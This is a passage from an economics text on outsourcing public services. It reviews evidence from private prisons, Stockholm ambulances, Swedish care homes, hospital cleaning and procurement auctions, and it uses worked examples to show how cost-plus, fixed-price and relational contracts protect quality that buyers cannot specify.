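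Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, modelled this incentive. If P is the daily fee, C the company's daily cost and d the number of extra days, the company's gain from a longer stay is

(P − C)·d − M·d²

M measures how hard it is to delay a release. The gain is greatest when d = (P − C)/(2M), so a higher profit per day leads to a longer delay. Suppose the fee is $123, the daily profit is $10 and M is 0.05. The company gains most by keeping the prisoner 100 extra days, which adds $500 to its profit. The state pays $12,300 for those days, so even a weak incentive for the company can be very expensive for taxpayers.

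Mukherjee tested the prediction in Mississippi, using 26,593 sentences of one to six years that men began between 1996 and 2004. About 19 percent of the sentences included time in a private prison. The men who spent time in one had longer sentences on average than the rest, so a simple comparison could have been misleading. But the state filled new private prisons within two weeks of opening them, so a prisoner's chance of going to one depended partly on the timing of his sentence. Mukherjee used this timing to estimate the effect of private prisons among otherwise similar prisoners.

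Prisoners in private prisons served about 90 extra days. The statistical range is roughly 38 to 141 days, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

A parole board of five state employees, not the companies, decided when to release prisoners, and its members had to agree unanimously. But the board considered each prisoner's misconduct record, which the prison's staff wrote. Among prisoners admitted from 2000 onward, 46 percent of those in private prisons had at least one recorded violation, against 18 percent in public prisons. Adjusted for the prisoners' characteristics, the gap was between 9 and 14 percentage points.

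Private guards may have written up more violations to keep beds full, or worse guards or harsher conditions may have led to more misconduct. Guards in Mississippi's private prisons earned about $35,000 a year, against $50,000 in public prisons. Private prisons may also have recorded misconduct more carefully. Mukherjee could not use the timing of prison openings to study violations, because most of the prisons opened before the records began. The evidence for longer stays is therefore stronger than the evidence for what caused them. Both kinds of prison were accredited by the American Correctional Association, so meeting its standards did not prevent the difference.

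The effect on reoffending was unclear. Mukherjee's main estimate is that private prisons raised the share of prisoners who committed a new felony within three years by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of about 25 percent. The range runs from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 9.1, which is too wide to confirm or rule out an effect as large as the one in Florida.

Mississippi law required private prisons to cost at least 10 percent less per day. Mukherjee calculates that longer stays used up about 48 percent of that saving, based on an estimate that private prisoners served an extra 4.8 percent of their sentences. This probably understates the loss, because most prisoners were released early, so the extra days were a larger share of the time they served. Private prisoners served 967 days on average, and would have served 877 without the extra 90. At Mukherjee's costs of $50,000 a year in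 a public prison and $45,000 in a private one, the longer stay cuts the saving per prisoner from about $12,000 to roughly $900. Even if the extra time was only 4.8 percent of the sentence, it used up nearly two-thirds of the saving.

American private prison contracts often guarantee payment for a minimum number of prisoners. When a prison holds fewer than that number, the company earns no more by keeping someone longer, but the state also doesn't save money by releasing people early. In 2001, two of Mississippi's private prisons received a guarantee for 90 percent of their beds, but they were usually fuller than that, so the guarantee usually made no difference.

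The fee can also tempt a company to try to get more people sent to prison. Mukherjee cites a case where a private prison company paid two judges more than $2.6 million to lengthen sentences and send young offenders to its facility.

### What federal inspectors found

In 2016, the federal Bureau of Prisons held about 22,000 people in 14 contract prisons at a cost of more than $600 million a year (Horowitz, 2016), or about $75 per prisoner per day. The Justice Department's inspector general compared these prisons with similar public ones for fiscal years 2011 to 2014 (DOJ OIG, 2016). The contract prisons had more safety and security incidents per prisoner in most of the key areas examined, and the inspector general concluded that the Bureau needed to monitor its contractors better.

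The prison company GEO Group replied that the two sets of prisons were too different to compare and that the figures showed contract prisons to be as safe or safer. GEO has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its point about comparability is reasonable, because the Bureau had used contractors to house non-citizens convicted of crimes. Researchers raise the same objection to studies that favour private prisons. The inspector general's findings are a good reason to supervise contractors more closely, but weaker evidence that private management caused the incidents.

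The Justice Department's inspector general also audited individual prisons, and raised concerns about staffing after riots at the Reeves County Detention Center in Texas and at the Adams County Correctional Center, which CoreCivic operated. The Reeves audit led to repayments. CoreCivic disputed parts of the Adams County analysis.

### Paying for results

Volokh argues that private prisons have not had a fair test because governments seldom pay for the results they want. Contracts usually specify inputs, such as guards, or outputs, such as the number of prisoners who complete a course. The public cares more about outcomes, such as violence, prisoners' health and reoffending. Volokh proposes that part of a company's fee should depend on these outcomes, and that the company should have more freedom to decide how to improve them.

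Suppose a prison releases 400 people a year, a quarter of whom would normally commit a new felony within three years. A training programme costs $1,000 per prisoner and reduces that share to a fifth, so it keeps 20 people from reoffending at a total cost of $400,000. A company paid a daily fee has no financial reason to run the programme. If the company instead received a bonus for each person who did not reoffend, the additional bonuses would cover the programme's cost if each were $20,000.

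But the number of people who reoffend would typically vary by eight or nine a year through chance alone. With a bonus of $20,000 per person, that would raise or lower the company's income by around $170,000. A large company could absorb that more easily than a small nonprofit, and critics worry that such contracts would drive small operators away. Volokh suggests tying only part of the fee to results. That reduces the risk but weakens the incentive, and at $10,000 per person the programme would no longer be worth running.

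Critics also expect companies to seek out the prisoners least likely to reoffend and neglect those hardest to help. Volokh would give companies no say in which prisoners they receive and would pay more for success with difficult cases. Companies might also falsify results, though this would be harder with reoffending, which the police and courts record, than with assaults, which the prison itself records. If Tennessee had paid its prisons for reporting few injuries, a prison could have earned more by leaving injuries unreported.

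Any payment formula would leave out some outcomes, and a company would have a reason to neglect them, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Volokh accepts this danger but thinks the available measures cover the important parts of prison quality reasonably well, and that the risks do not justify refusing to experiment. The case for trying contracts that pay for results is good, especially where the alternative is a daily fee that ignores reoffending. Taft's contract included performance bonuses, but the evidence from that one prison is too limited to show whether paying for results works.

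If the company still received a daily fee, a bonus for low reoffending would not remove its reward for longer stays. A fixed sum per prisoner would remove that reward, but the company would then profit from early releases and might overlook serious misconduct to obtain them. Mukherjee recommends that independent committees check whether violations are genuine, which would help under either form of payment.

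### Which predictions the evidence can test

The prediction that private prisons have lower running costs has held up fairly well, though the saving may be small. This is a weak test of the model, because many other theories also predict that a company paying lower wages would save money.

The model allows quality to be higher or lower in private prisons, so findings about quality cannot refute it. They can test Hart and colleagues' separate judgment that cost cutting in prisons does about as much damage as it saves. The Florida comparison with nonprofits supports that judgment, because additional reoffending probably cancelled the saving. The comparison with state-run facilities is inconclusive, and the Mississippi estimate for reoffending is too imprecise to test the judgment.

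Nobody has measured how often prison managers look for innovations, or how often a public manager drops one because the government would not approve it. Private and public prisons differ in who controls them, but also in wages, size, prisoners and methods of payment, so a difference in results could come from any of these.

The model does not cover the longer stays in Mississippi. The contractor in the model receives a fixed price for a fixed service and can gain only by changing how it provides that service, but a company paid a daily fee can also gain when prisoners stay longer.

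The American evidence also shows little about how the power of the incentive affects quality, because nearly all the companies worked for a fixed daily fee. France is a rare exception. Since 1990 it has paid companies on cost-plus terms to provide meals, health care and training in some prisons, while public employees do all the guarding. Kantorowicz reports that from 1999 to 2003 these prisons cost between 8 and 33 percent more than comparable public ones and provided better services. One would expect both results at s = 0, but the French government also kept control of the guards, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the payment terms from the effect of control.

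## Evidence from ambulances, care homes, cleaning and defence

A government that outsources a service usually changes three things at once. It gives a private company the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, it replaces an annual budget with a fixed price, and it makes firms bid for work that nobody competed for before. If quality then falls, the cause could be ownership, the payment rule or competition. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model concerns ownership, and Laffont and Tirole's concerns the payment rule. Neither deals with how quality changes when more firms bid for the same contract. Researchers have studied all three in services other than prisons, though rarely one at a time:

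| Service | Ownership | Payment rule | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances in Stockholm | Public or private | A fixed annual sum for both | Private firms won tenders, but the public company kept its areas without one |
| Care homes in Sweden | Private firms allowed in | A fixed fee per resident for contractors | Rose at the same time |
| Hospital cleaning in England | Hospital staff or a contractor | Probably differs | Probably differs |
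| Small US defence contracts | Private throughout | The same | More bidders |
| Public contracts in Italy | Private throughout | The same | More bidders, or another way of picking the winner |

No buyer in these cases changed s, the supplier's share of each extra dollar of cost, while keeping the same owner. The French bus contracts remain the better evidence for that comparison.

### Two ambulances for the same street

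In Stockholm County, private and public ambulances work side by side. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, analysed nearly 1.1 million callouts there between 2009 and 2016. The county pays each provider a fixed annual sum to keep a set number of ambulances staffed and ready. Private firms won at auction five-year contracts for five of the county's seven sectors. In 2005 the county reserved the other two, in central and western Stockholm, for its own ambulance company, without explaining why.

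The contracts covered speed and staffing. A crew had to be ready to leave within 90 seconds of an emergency call, or 180 seconds of a less urgent one. The county could fine a firm up to 3 percent of the contract's value for slow responses, ambulances out of service and crews without a specialist nurse. It also monitored how long ambulances took to reach patients, but no payment or fine depended on whether patients survived.

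Callers and ambulance crews have no choice over which ambulance goes to which patient. The dispatcher sends the nearest available ambulance to the most urgent calls, but may send one from further away to milder cases to keep the area covered. Ownership does not affect either decision.

This alone would not make the comparison fair, because the public stations are mostly in the inner city and the private ones in the suburbs. Private ambulances' patients were about 1.25 years younger on average and generally healthier, so fewer of them died in the raw figures. Knutsson and Tyrefors therefore divided the county into rectangles of about 190 by 130 metres and compared callers within the same rectangle. If the public ambulance that normally covers a street is busy, the next caller there may get a private one, so which kind arrives depends on where the ambulances happen to be, not on the caller's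 health. About 16,000 rectangles had callers served by each kind of ambulance. They also adjusted for the year, month and urgency of the call.

As a check, they compared the two groups of patients on 36 characteristics from before the ambulance arrived, such as age, sex and earlier diagnoses. Two differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and both were tiny.

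### Faster arrivals and more deaths

Public crews took an average of 108 seconds to respond to a call and 717 seconds to reach the patient. Private crews were 8 seconds faster to respond and 61 seconds faster to reach the patient. An hour of ambulance service also cost about 20 percent less from the private firms, at €93.90 compared with €116.70 from the public company. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that using the public company for every hour would have added about €6.2 million to an annual bill of €41.6 million. But the public company had not had to win a tender for its sectors, so part of the cost gap may be due to a lack of competition rather than public ownership.

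More of the private ambulances' patients died:

| Time since the callout | Death rate, public ambulances | Increase with a private ambulance | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.48% | 0.10 points | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 1 month | 5.80% | 0.14 points | −0.02 to 0.30 |
| 6 months | 12.90% | 0.11 points | −0.10 to 0.33 |
| 1 year | 17.58% | 0.26 points | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| 3 years | 30.66% | 0.42 points | 0.13 to 0.71 |

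An increase of 0.42 percentage points on a base of about 31 percent is a 1.4 percent higher risk of dying within three years. Knutsson and Tyrefors converted this to deaths by multiplying 0.42 percent by the roughly 100,000 patients that private ambulances served each year, which gives 420, with a statistical range of about 130 to 710. In their own sample, private firms handled closer to 80,000 callouts a year, which would give about 340 deaths.

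These people died within three years and would otherwise have lived longer, though not necessarily by much, since many were old and frail. To allow for this, Knutsson and Tyrefors valued the lost years of life. Even when they counted each year as worth only a tenth of a year in full health, the loss came to €10 million a year, more than the €6.2 million saved.

### Patients left at home

Public crews left about 10 percent of their patients at home, and the share was 3.2 percentage points higher for private crews. The firms earned nothing extra from this, because the county did not pay them per patient. Some of these decisions were probably wrong. Private crews' patients were 1.2 points less likely to enter hospital within a day, which suggests that more than a third of the additional people left at home would have been admitted if the crew had taken them in.

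Private crews were also 35 percent more likely to record a vague diagnosis such as "general other", and they identified fewer cases of heart disease and stroke. They recorded cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss, as often as public crews did. The extra deaths occurred mainly among patients the crews had left at home.

If those decisions account for the whole increase in deaths, staying at home raised a patient's risk of dying within three years by about 13 percentage points, or 43 percent. Knutsson and Tyrefors find this plausible because, in medical studies, proper treatment of heart disease and stroke reduced deaths by 26 to 65 percent. But only about a fifth of the patients whom public ambulances took to hospital had such conditions, and crews presumably left the milder cases at home. An effect of 13 percentage points therefore seems high for this decision alone. Worse care at the scene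 may have contributed, or the true increase in deaths may lie in the lower part of the range.

Staffing differences may explain why private crews made worse decisions. The contract required each emergency crew to include a nurse with a master's degree, but left the firm to decide how to attract and keep good ones. About 21 percent of private employees left their firm each year, compared with 13 percent at the public company. Private specialist nurses had school grades 0.23 standard deviations lower on average. Private employees earned about 10 percent more a year but worked at least 17 percent more hours, so their hourly pay was roughly 7 percent lower. One firm hired its staff through a subsidiary, which let it avoid the legal limit of 200 hours of overtime a year.

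Staffing an ambulance with overworked nurses who hold the right degree counts as shading. One private firm also breached its contract by sending out crews without a specialist nurse, and paid a fine. Some of the evidence on overtime and training comes from newspapers and unions, and Knutsson and Tyrefors acknowledge they cannot rule out other explanations. For example, the best nurses might prefer to work in central Stockholm, where most of the public stations are. But the result held when they used only stations in or near the inner city.

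Cheaper staffing, as in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, explains these results more convincingly than Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. The multitask model would also predict better performance on what the county measured and worse on the rest, but a crew that sets off eight seconds sooner doesn't have less time to examine the patient.

A stricter contract might have prevented the harm. Stockholm tightened its requirements considerably in the 2017 tender, and *Upphandla bättre* (Tyrefors 2024), a funding application, proposed repeating the comparison with data from 2017 to 2023. If private crews no longer did worse, the old contract was probably at fault, but if they still did, ambulance care may be a service that no practical contract can describe well enough. The project is due to end in July 2027, and IFN's project page, *Procure Better*, lists no results yet.

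### Cleaning English hospitals

*Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* supports the same conclusion as the ambulance study, but its design is much weaker. It covers 126 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, from 2010 to 2014. According to the University of Oxford, 51 outsourced their cleaning and 75 employed their own cleaners. MRSA is a bacterium that resists many antibiotics and can spread on hands and surfaces. The trusts that outsourced had more MRSA cases per 100,000 days of hospital care, and their patients rated the wards as less clean. These trusts also had fewer cleaners per bed and spent less on cleaning.

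A trust can count its infections but can't easily prove that a particular cleaner caused one, so a cleaning contract can do little to penalise the contractor for them. That makes infection a good test of noncontractible quality. But the trusts had chosen whether to outsource, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affect infection. The researchers also had no data on staff turnover or recruitment, so they could not examine why standards might be lower. The study compares contractors with hospital employees, so it can't separate any effect of ownership from the effects of tendering and of the price the trust agreed to pay.

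### Fewer deaths after Swedish care homes opened to private firms

Swedish municipalities pay for nearly all elderly care, and during the 1990s and 2000s many began to let private firms bid to run their care homes. The winning firm typically receives a fixed fee per resident for about four years. The municipality usually owns the building and decides who gets a place, and a home with a free room cannot turn anyone away.

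*Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) examined deaths in 276 of Sweden's 290 municipalities from 1990 to 2009. Over that period, 85 of them opened their care homes to tender and 190 did not. The 85 were more urban, better educated and healthier to begin with, so directly comparing the two groups' death rates would be misleading.

Bergman and colleagues looked instead at how the death rate of people aged 70 and over changed when a municipality opened its homes. They compared this with the change among people aged 60 to 69 in the same place, few of whom live in care homes, and then made the same comparison in municipalities that had not opened theirs. If the death rate fell by 6 percent in the older group and 4 percent in the younger group, while the falls elsewhere were 5 and 4 percent, the estimated effect would be a fall of 1 percent.

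The actual estimate was a fall of 1.7 percent, or 1.9 percent in a version that allowed more freely for different trends. Bergman and colleagues calculate that this means about four extra weeks of life for someone entering a home, where people live for about two years on average. A resident's yearly risk of death falls from 50 to 48.3 percent, a relative fall of 3.4 percent. That matches a fall of 1.7 percent in the whole age group if about half of those who die are care home residents. An earlier survey in Stockholm supports that assumption, as it found that about half of people aged 75 and over were living in care homes in the months before they died.

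The cost per resident also fell by 1.7 percent, but total spending did not change. An early draft, *In-House Provision, Procurement and Quality* (Bergman, Lundberg and Spagnolo), reported fewer injuries as well, and no drop in residents' satisfaction. The abstract of the journal version, *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), repeats the mortality result but does not mention costs.

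Some people may have lived longer because they got a place in a home, rather than because care inside the homes improved. Bergman and colleagues suggest that municipalities added beds, which would explain why total spending stayed the same. The result also depends on the assumption that nothing else at the time helped the over-70s but not people in their sixties. This assumption is reasonable because the two age groups had followed similar paths in both sets of municipalities before the change.

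### Why the two Swedish results differ

The ambulance study compares private and public crews working in the same market, while the care home study compares whole municipalities before and after private firms could enter, so it includes any change in the public homes. If tenders led public homes to improve more than private ones, deaths in the municipality would fall even though the private homes were worse. Both results could then be true of a single service. Only about a tenth of Swedish care homes were private in 2008, so they seem unlikely to have caused the whole fall in deaths on their own.

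So one possible explanation is that competition forced managers of both public and private homes to improve. Competition does not always raise quality. Bergman and colleagues cite research by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, who found that when British hospitals competed at negotiated prices in the 1990s, waiting times, which officials measured, fell, but quality that nobody measured or published got worse. Studies of hospitals with regulated prices often find that competition improves quality, since a hospital that cannot lower its price has to attract patients in other ways. Swedish care homes competed on price, and Bergman and colleagues had not expected quality to rise.

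Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest another reason, which is that ambulance patients cannot choose their provider. This is unlikely to explain much, because care home residents could rarely choose theirs either. Only seven municipalities had introduced a choice of home by 2009.

Until a new procurement law came into force in 2008, the municipalities themselves were relatively free to decide which bidder to hire, so a firm with a poor reputation could lose future contracts. The market was also growing quickly, which made those contracts more valuable. In terms of the earlier illustration, r was high. Bergman and colleagues wondered whether their result would hold under the stricter law. Konkurrensverket (2025), the Swedish Competition Authority, concluded that suppliers often have too little incentive to deliver high quality once they have won a public tender. It contrasted this with private contracts,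 in which long-term relationships and mutual trust matter more.

Care homes may also have more room for useful innovation than ambulance services. A new manager can reorganise meals, night rounds and how staff divide the work. The ambulance contracts and regulations already fixed most of the equipment and the crew's qualifications, which left staffing as the main way to save money. In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, private quality can therefore be higher in care homes and lower in ambulance services. But neither Swedish study measured how often managers tried new methods.

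Finally, care homes are easier to monitor than ambulances. A resident stays for about two years, and relatives and municipal officials can visit. An ambulance crew sees a patient once, with nobody else there to judge the diagnosis, and if the patient dies months later, hardly anyone will connect the death with the decision to leave them at home. The crews themselves have no regular way of learning whether they were right. A study by Shin-Yi Chou, which Bergman and colleagues cite, supports the idea that monitoring matters. It found that for-profit care homes were worse than nonprofit ones only when residents had dementia or no close relatives. But about three quarters of residents in Swedish care homes have dementia, so many could not have complained effectively themselves. Competition and monitoring seem the most likely explanations, though neither study tests them separately.

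### More bidders for the same contract

Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) isolated the effect of competition in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*. The US Department of Defense must advertise a contract on a public website if it expects the value to exceed $25,000. Below that amount, officials may invite firms they know. Contracts just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the advertising. The suppliers were all private, and the lowest sealed bid won in either case.

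The study covers contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. These are tiny by the standards of fighter jets, but the department's median contract is worth only $19,800. Advertising had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of advertising |
|---|---|
| Number of bids | About 60 percent more |
| Distance from the winner to the buying office | 60 percent greater |
| Chance that the winner is a small business | 14 percent lower |
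| Price | 6 percent lower |
| Probability of a cost overrun | 7 percent higher |
| Probability of a delay | 8 percent higher |

Performance suffered mainly in contracts for services and other complex work. When the army buys a standard product, almost any bidder can deliver it, so the lower price is a real gain. A complex job is harder to describe in full, and a firm that misjudges it may submit the lowest bid and then need more money and time.

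Most of the decline came from a change in which firms won. The advertised contracts attracted firms that were slightly cheaper but considerably more likely to run over budget. So, unlike with shading, a buyer could get worse results after opening up a tender even if no firm changed its behaviour. However, the study measured overruns and delays, which appear in the department's records, so it does not show what happened to unrecorded qualities.

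Carril and colleagues then modelled the buyer's decision to advertise, the firms' decisions to bid and the winner's later performance, to estimate what would happen under other rules. Advertising complex purchases added more in overruns than it saved through lower prices. The cheapest policy would be to advertise nearly all fully specified products but few complex ones, which would cut costs by about 1.5 percent, or $104 million a year. Letting officials decide would work best for moderately complex purchases. Officials know which firms are reliable, but they also tend to favour existing suppliers.

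### Rejecting the lowest bid in Italy

Some Italian public buyers have tried to avoid unrealistically low bids by refusing to give the contract to the lowest bidder. Carril and colleagues quote the economist Francesco Decarolis's description of the rule. The buyer sets aside the highest and lowest tenth of the bids and averages the rest. It then averages the remaining bids below that first average. The contract goes to the lowest bid above this second average, and the winner receives the price it bid.

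Suppose ten firms bid 70, 80, 82, 84, 86, 88, 90, 92, 94 and 98. The buyer sets aside 70 and 98, and the other eight average 87. The four bids below 87 average 83, so the firm that bid 84 wins. In an ordinary auction, the firm that bid 70 would have won. If that firm could have done the job for 70, the Italian rule costs the buyer 14. If it would have abandoned the work or demanded more money halfway through, the extra 14 may be well spent.

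The rule also changes how firms bid. A firm wins by bidding near the middle of the field, so it has to guess the other bids and gains little from finding a cheaper way to work. Decarolis showed in 2018 that prices under this rule can rise towards the buyer's maximum as more firms take part. But the ordinary auction also has problems. Carril and colleagues list an earlier Decarolis paper, from 2014, among the evidence that awards designed to promote price competition can do worse than less competitive ones. These comparisons concern how the buyer chooses a winner. Under either rule the winner is a private firm paid its own bid, so the comparisons provide no evidence about public ownership or cost-plus payment.

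Coviello and Mariniello (2014) studied an Italian rule that, like the American one, requires buyers to advertise contracts above a certain value. Advertising brought more bids and significantly lower prices, but no increase in delays. Carril and colleagues give two reasons why this need not contradict their findings. Most of the Italian contracts used the average-bid rule, which screens out the very low bids that might lead to trouble later. Advertising also increased competition proportionally much less in Italy, where it added about 3 bidders to 36, than in the United States, where it added about 2 to 3.5.

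## How buyers protect quality they cannot specify

The Italian average-bid rule screens out bidders that promise too much, but it gives the winner no reason to protect qualities that the contract leaves out. A buyer who cares about those qualities can reward the supplier less for saving money, offer it more work if it performs well, or make it bear some of the harm from its own cost cuts. The buyer can also try to keep the supplier from feeling cheated, because people who feel cheated often do only what they must.

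### Cost-plus for work that will change

Laffont and Tirole would lower s, the supplier's share of each extra dollar of cost, when the supplier might skimp on the quality of an experience good. Buyers of complicated buildings often choose cost-plus contracts, where s is zero, but Bajari and Tadelis (2001) give a different reason for this choice in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*. In their model, a fixed price causes problems because plans change.

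Suppose the roofer strips the school's old roof and finds rotten beams that weren't on the plans. Under cost-plus, the school orders new beams and pays the bill. Under a fixed price, the two sides must first agree on a change order, a written amendment that sets a price for the extra work. The school can't easily switch roofers mid-job, and only the current one knows what the beams will cost, so they haggle while the classrooms are exposed to the rain.

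Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give a short version of the model. The buyer decides how complete to make the plans, and τ is the probability that they cover whatever happens. With probability 1 − τ the project needs changes, which cause a greater loss under a fixed price. Production itself costs more under cost-plus. For any given set of plans, cost-plus is better when

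(1 − τ) × (extra loss from changes under a fixed price) > extra production cost under cost-plus

If the extra loss is 40 and the extra production cost is 10, cost-plus is better once the probability of a change exceeds one in four.

More complete plans make changes rarer, but they cost the buyer more, especially for a complex project. In the following invented example, a change causes a loss of 50 under a fixed price and 10 under cost-plus, and production costs 10 more under cost-plus. Plans of completeness τ cost Tτ²/2, where T measures the project's complexity, and the buyer chooses the best τ for each contract.

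| Complexity T | Contract | Chance that the plans suffice | Cost of plans | Expected loss from changes | Extra production cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fixed price | 100% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | Cost-plus | 100% | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 50 | Fixed price | 100% | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 | Cost-plus | 20% | 1 | 8 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | Fixed price | 50% | 12.5 | 25 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 100 | Cost-plus | 10% | 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 19.5 |

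Cost-plus becomes cheaper than a fixed price once complexity (T) exceeds about 37. At a complexity of 50, a buyer who wants a fixed price spends 25 on plans to rule out any changes, and would do better to start with a rough design under cost-plus and change it as the work proceeds. An earlier version of the paper, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, applies the same reasoning to the choice between making a product and buying it, and finds that complexity also favours making it in-house.

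This argument holds even if the contractor would never shade quality, and it can favour a different contract than a concern about shading would. Hospital cleaning rarely needs new plans, which favours a fixed price, although the hospital cannot verify much of the work. A new rocket engine needs constant changes, which favours cost-plus, even if a test stand can measure everything the buyer wants from it.

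Bajari and colleagues cite a survey of buyers and contractors on 36 building projects. Respondents associated cost-plus contracts with better incentives for quality, more flexibility and fewer quarrels, and fixed-price contracts with lower costs and less work for the buyer's staff.

Bajari and colleagues also examined about 4,100 private building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Buyers negotiated with a chosen contractor on 43 percent of them and held open auctions for 18 percent, while public buyers in the region used open auctions for 97 percent of their projects. Private buyers were more likely to negotiate when a project was larger or involved more trades. The data do not record how the buyer paid or how the project turned out, so the researchers rely on industry accounts that negotiated contracts are mostly cost-plus and auctioned ones nearly always fixed-price.

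Fear of shading could also explain why buyers avoid auctions for complex projects. Bajari and colleagues give this explanation less weight because contractors usually post a performance bond, under which a bonding company pays if the contractor fails to build to the plans. But shading doesn't breach the contract, so a bond doesn't cover it. The cheap membrane satisfied everything in the school's contract, so the bonding company would have paid nothing.

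The evidence that changes are expensive is firmer. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that adapting highway paving contracts cost 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. Some bidders also profit from bad plans by spotting a flaw their rivals have missed, bidding low to win the job, and recovering the money through change orders.

Besides the waste, the main drawback of cost-plus contracts is that buyers cannot easily award them by competition. If contractors bid only on the fee, the firm with the least other work may bid lowest, and it may also be the least efficient. A buyer who negotiates instead has to trust the judgment of an official, who may favour certain firms.

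### Fixed-price development in the United States

In 2014, NASA hired Boeing for up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX for up to $2.6 billion, both at fixed prices, to develop spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew only in 2024, and NASA brought the capsule home empty after trouble with its thrusters. By early 2025, Boeing had recorded losses of about $2 billion on the programme.

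The fixed price spared taxpayers most of Boeing's overruns, but NASA still did not get a second working spacecraft on time. The fixed price cannot fully explain Boeing's delay, because SpaceX succeeded under the same kind of contract. SpaceX had already flown a cargo capsule to the station, so its design was arguably more complete at the start. Bajari and Tadelis would expect a fixed price to work under those conditions.

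Current US policy allows cost-plus contracts in such cases. At NASA, non-fixed-price contracts above $35 million generally need the agency head's approval. The White House order of April 2026 also told each agency to review its ten largest non-fixed-price contracts within 90 days and try to renegotiate them. Research and the pre-production development of major systems are exempt from both the approval and the review.

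*Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) told agencies in June to adopt new contract rules by July 15, ahead of a formal change to the federal purchasing regulation. The rules exempt research and pre-production development from the new written justification, but officials must still record why they chose a particular type of contract.

So the policy puts more pressure on officials to use a fixed price when they buy a finished aircraft or spacecraft or hire consultants, but it does not require one for development. The rules also close a loophole, because contracts that pay a fixed sum for a set amount of effort instead of a result now need the same justification as cost-plus contracts.

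Quality gets less attention than cost. In a fixed-price contract, officials may reward things other than cost without a special justification, which helps with whatever they can measure. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *New Executive Order Directs Federal Agencies to Default to Firm Fixed-Price Contracts* (2026), earlier administrations pursued similar policies with mixed results.

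### The promise of more work

A buyer who can see poor quality but cannot prove it in court can still refuse to buy from the supplier again. This threat works only if the supplier expects to earn more from future contracts than it would save by lowering quality. Competition weakens the threat by reducing those expected earnings.

Suppose a buyer needs the same service every year. Each supplier's cost, including the cost of good quality, is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110, and it changes from year to year. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, or 110 if it has no rival. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a supplier that cuts quality can never bid again.

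| Suppliers allowed to bid | Average price | Future profit each supplier can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 103.3 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 96.7 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 1.6 |

If shading saves 10, a supplier in a group of three will not shade, because it would lose 15 in future profit. In a group of five it would lose only 6, so it will shade. With ten bidders, every bidder would plan to shade and bid 10 less, so the price would be 83.6 rather than the 93.6 in the table. Good quality therefore costs the buyer 16.4 a year, of which 10 pays for the quality itself and 6.4 comes from limiting competition. If shading saved only 1, the buyer could safely admit all ten suppliers, but if it saved 50, the buyer would have to rely on one.

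Calzolari and Spagnolo (2009), in *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening*, found a similar pattern in a more general model. A buyer should hold open auctions when unverifiable quality matters little, choose among a small group of loyal suppliers when it matters more, and keep renewing a contract with a single supplier when that quality is crucial. They compare Toyota, which keeps a small, stable group of trusted suppliers and gives the best ones more orders, with General Motors, which traditionally made its suppliers compete harder on price.

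A buyer can also promise a bonus for good work and decide for itself whether the supplier has earned it. This allows more competition, because future profit is no longer the supplier's only reason to do good work. But the supplier has to trust the buyer, who could withhold the bonus and hire someone else next time.

Shorter contracts also strengthen the threat. If the contract in the example lasted three years and the buyer could respond only at the end, a supplier in a group of three could save about 27 by shading quality throughout but would lose only about 12 in later profit.

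A few suppliers who meet often can also fix prices more easily. If the three suppliers agreed never to charge less than 110 and let the cheapest one do the work, each would expect future profits of 45 instead of 15. The buyer would pay 10 more a year, but each supplier would have more to lose by shading. Calzolari and Spagnolo show that a buyer may gain from such an agreement if unverifiable quality is very important and the buyer cannot charge suppliers a fee to take part.

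Private buyers can stop inviting a supplier that disappoints them. Public buyers often have to admit every qualified bidder and treat them equally, which protects against corruption but makes it hard to reward good work. *To discriminate or not to discriminate* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2025) compares two auctions that such a buyer could use to obtain unverifiable quality over repeated purchases. One is a low-price auction open to everyone on the same terms, and the other also scores past performance.

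### Rating contractors in Rome

Acea, which supplies electricity and water around Rome, tried scoring its contractors' past performance after several workers died on their sites. Its engineers listed 136 things to check when contractors worked on the electricity network, 51 about safety and 85 about quality. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) helped design the trial and analysed its results in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*.

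The engineers began recording scores in October 2007 without telling the contractors why. In December, Acea announced that it would stop choosing winners by price alone. Price would count for 75 percent of a bidder's score, and the firm's average rating over the previous twelve months would count for 25 percent. A firm with too few inspections would receive the average rating of the other bidders, so newcomers would not start at a disadvantage.

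Contractors met only about 25 percent of the requirements before the announcement. They were meeting more than 80 percent by the time of the first rated auction in May 2010, and compliance later settled at about 90 percent. Four of the twelve categories illustrate the change:

| Category | Before the announcement | Before rated auctions | During rated auctions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
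| Order on the worksite | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Worksite safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Underground works | 40% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
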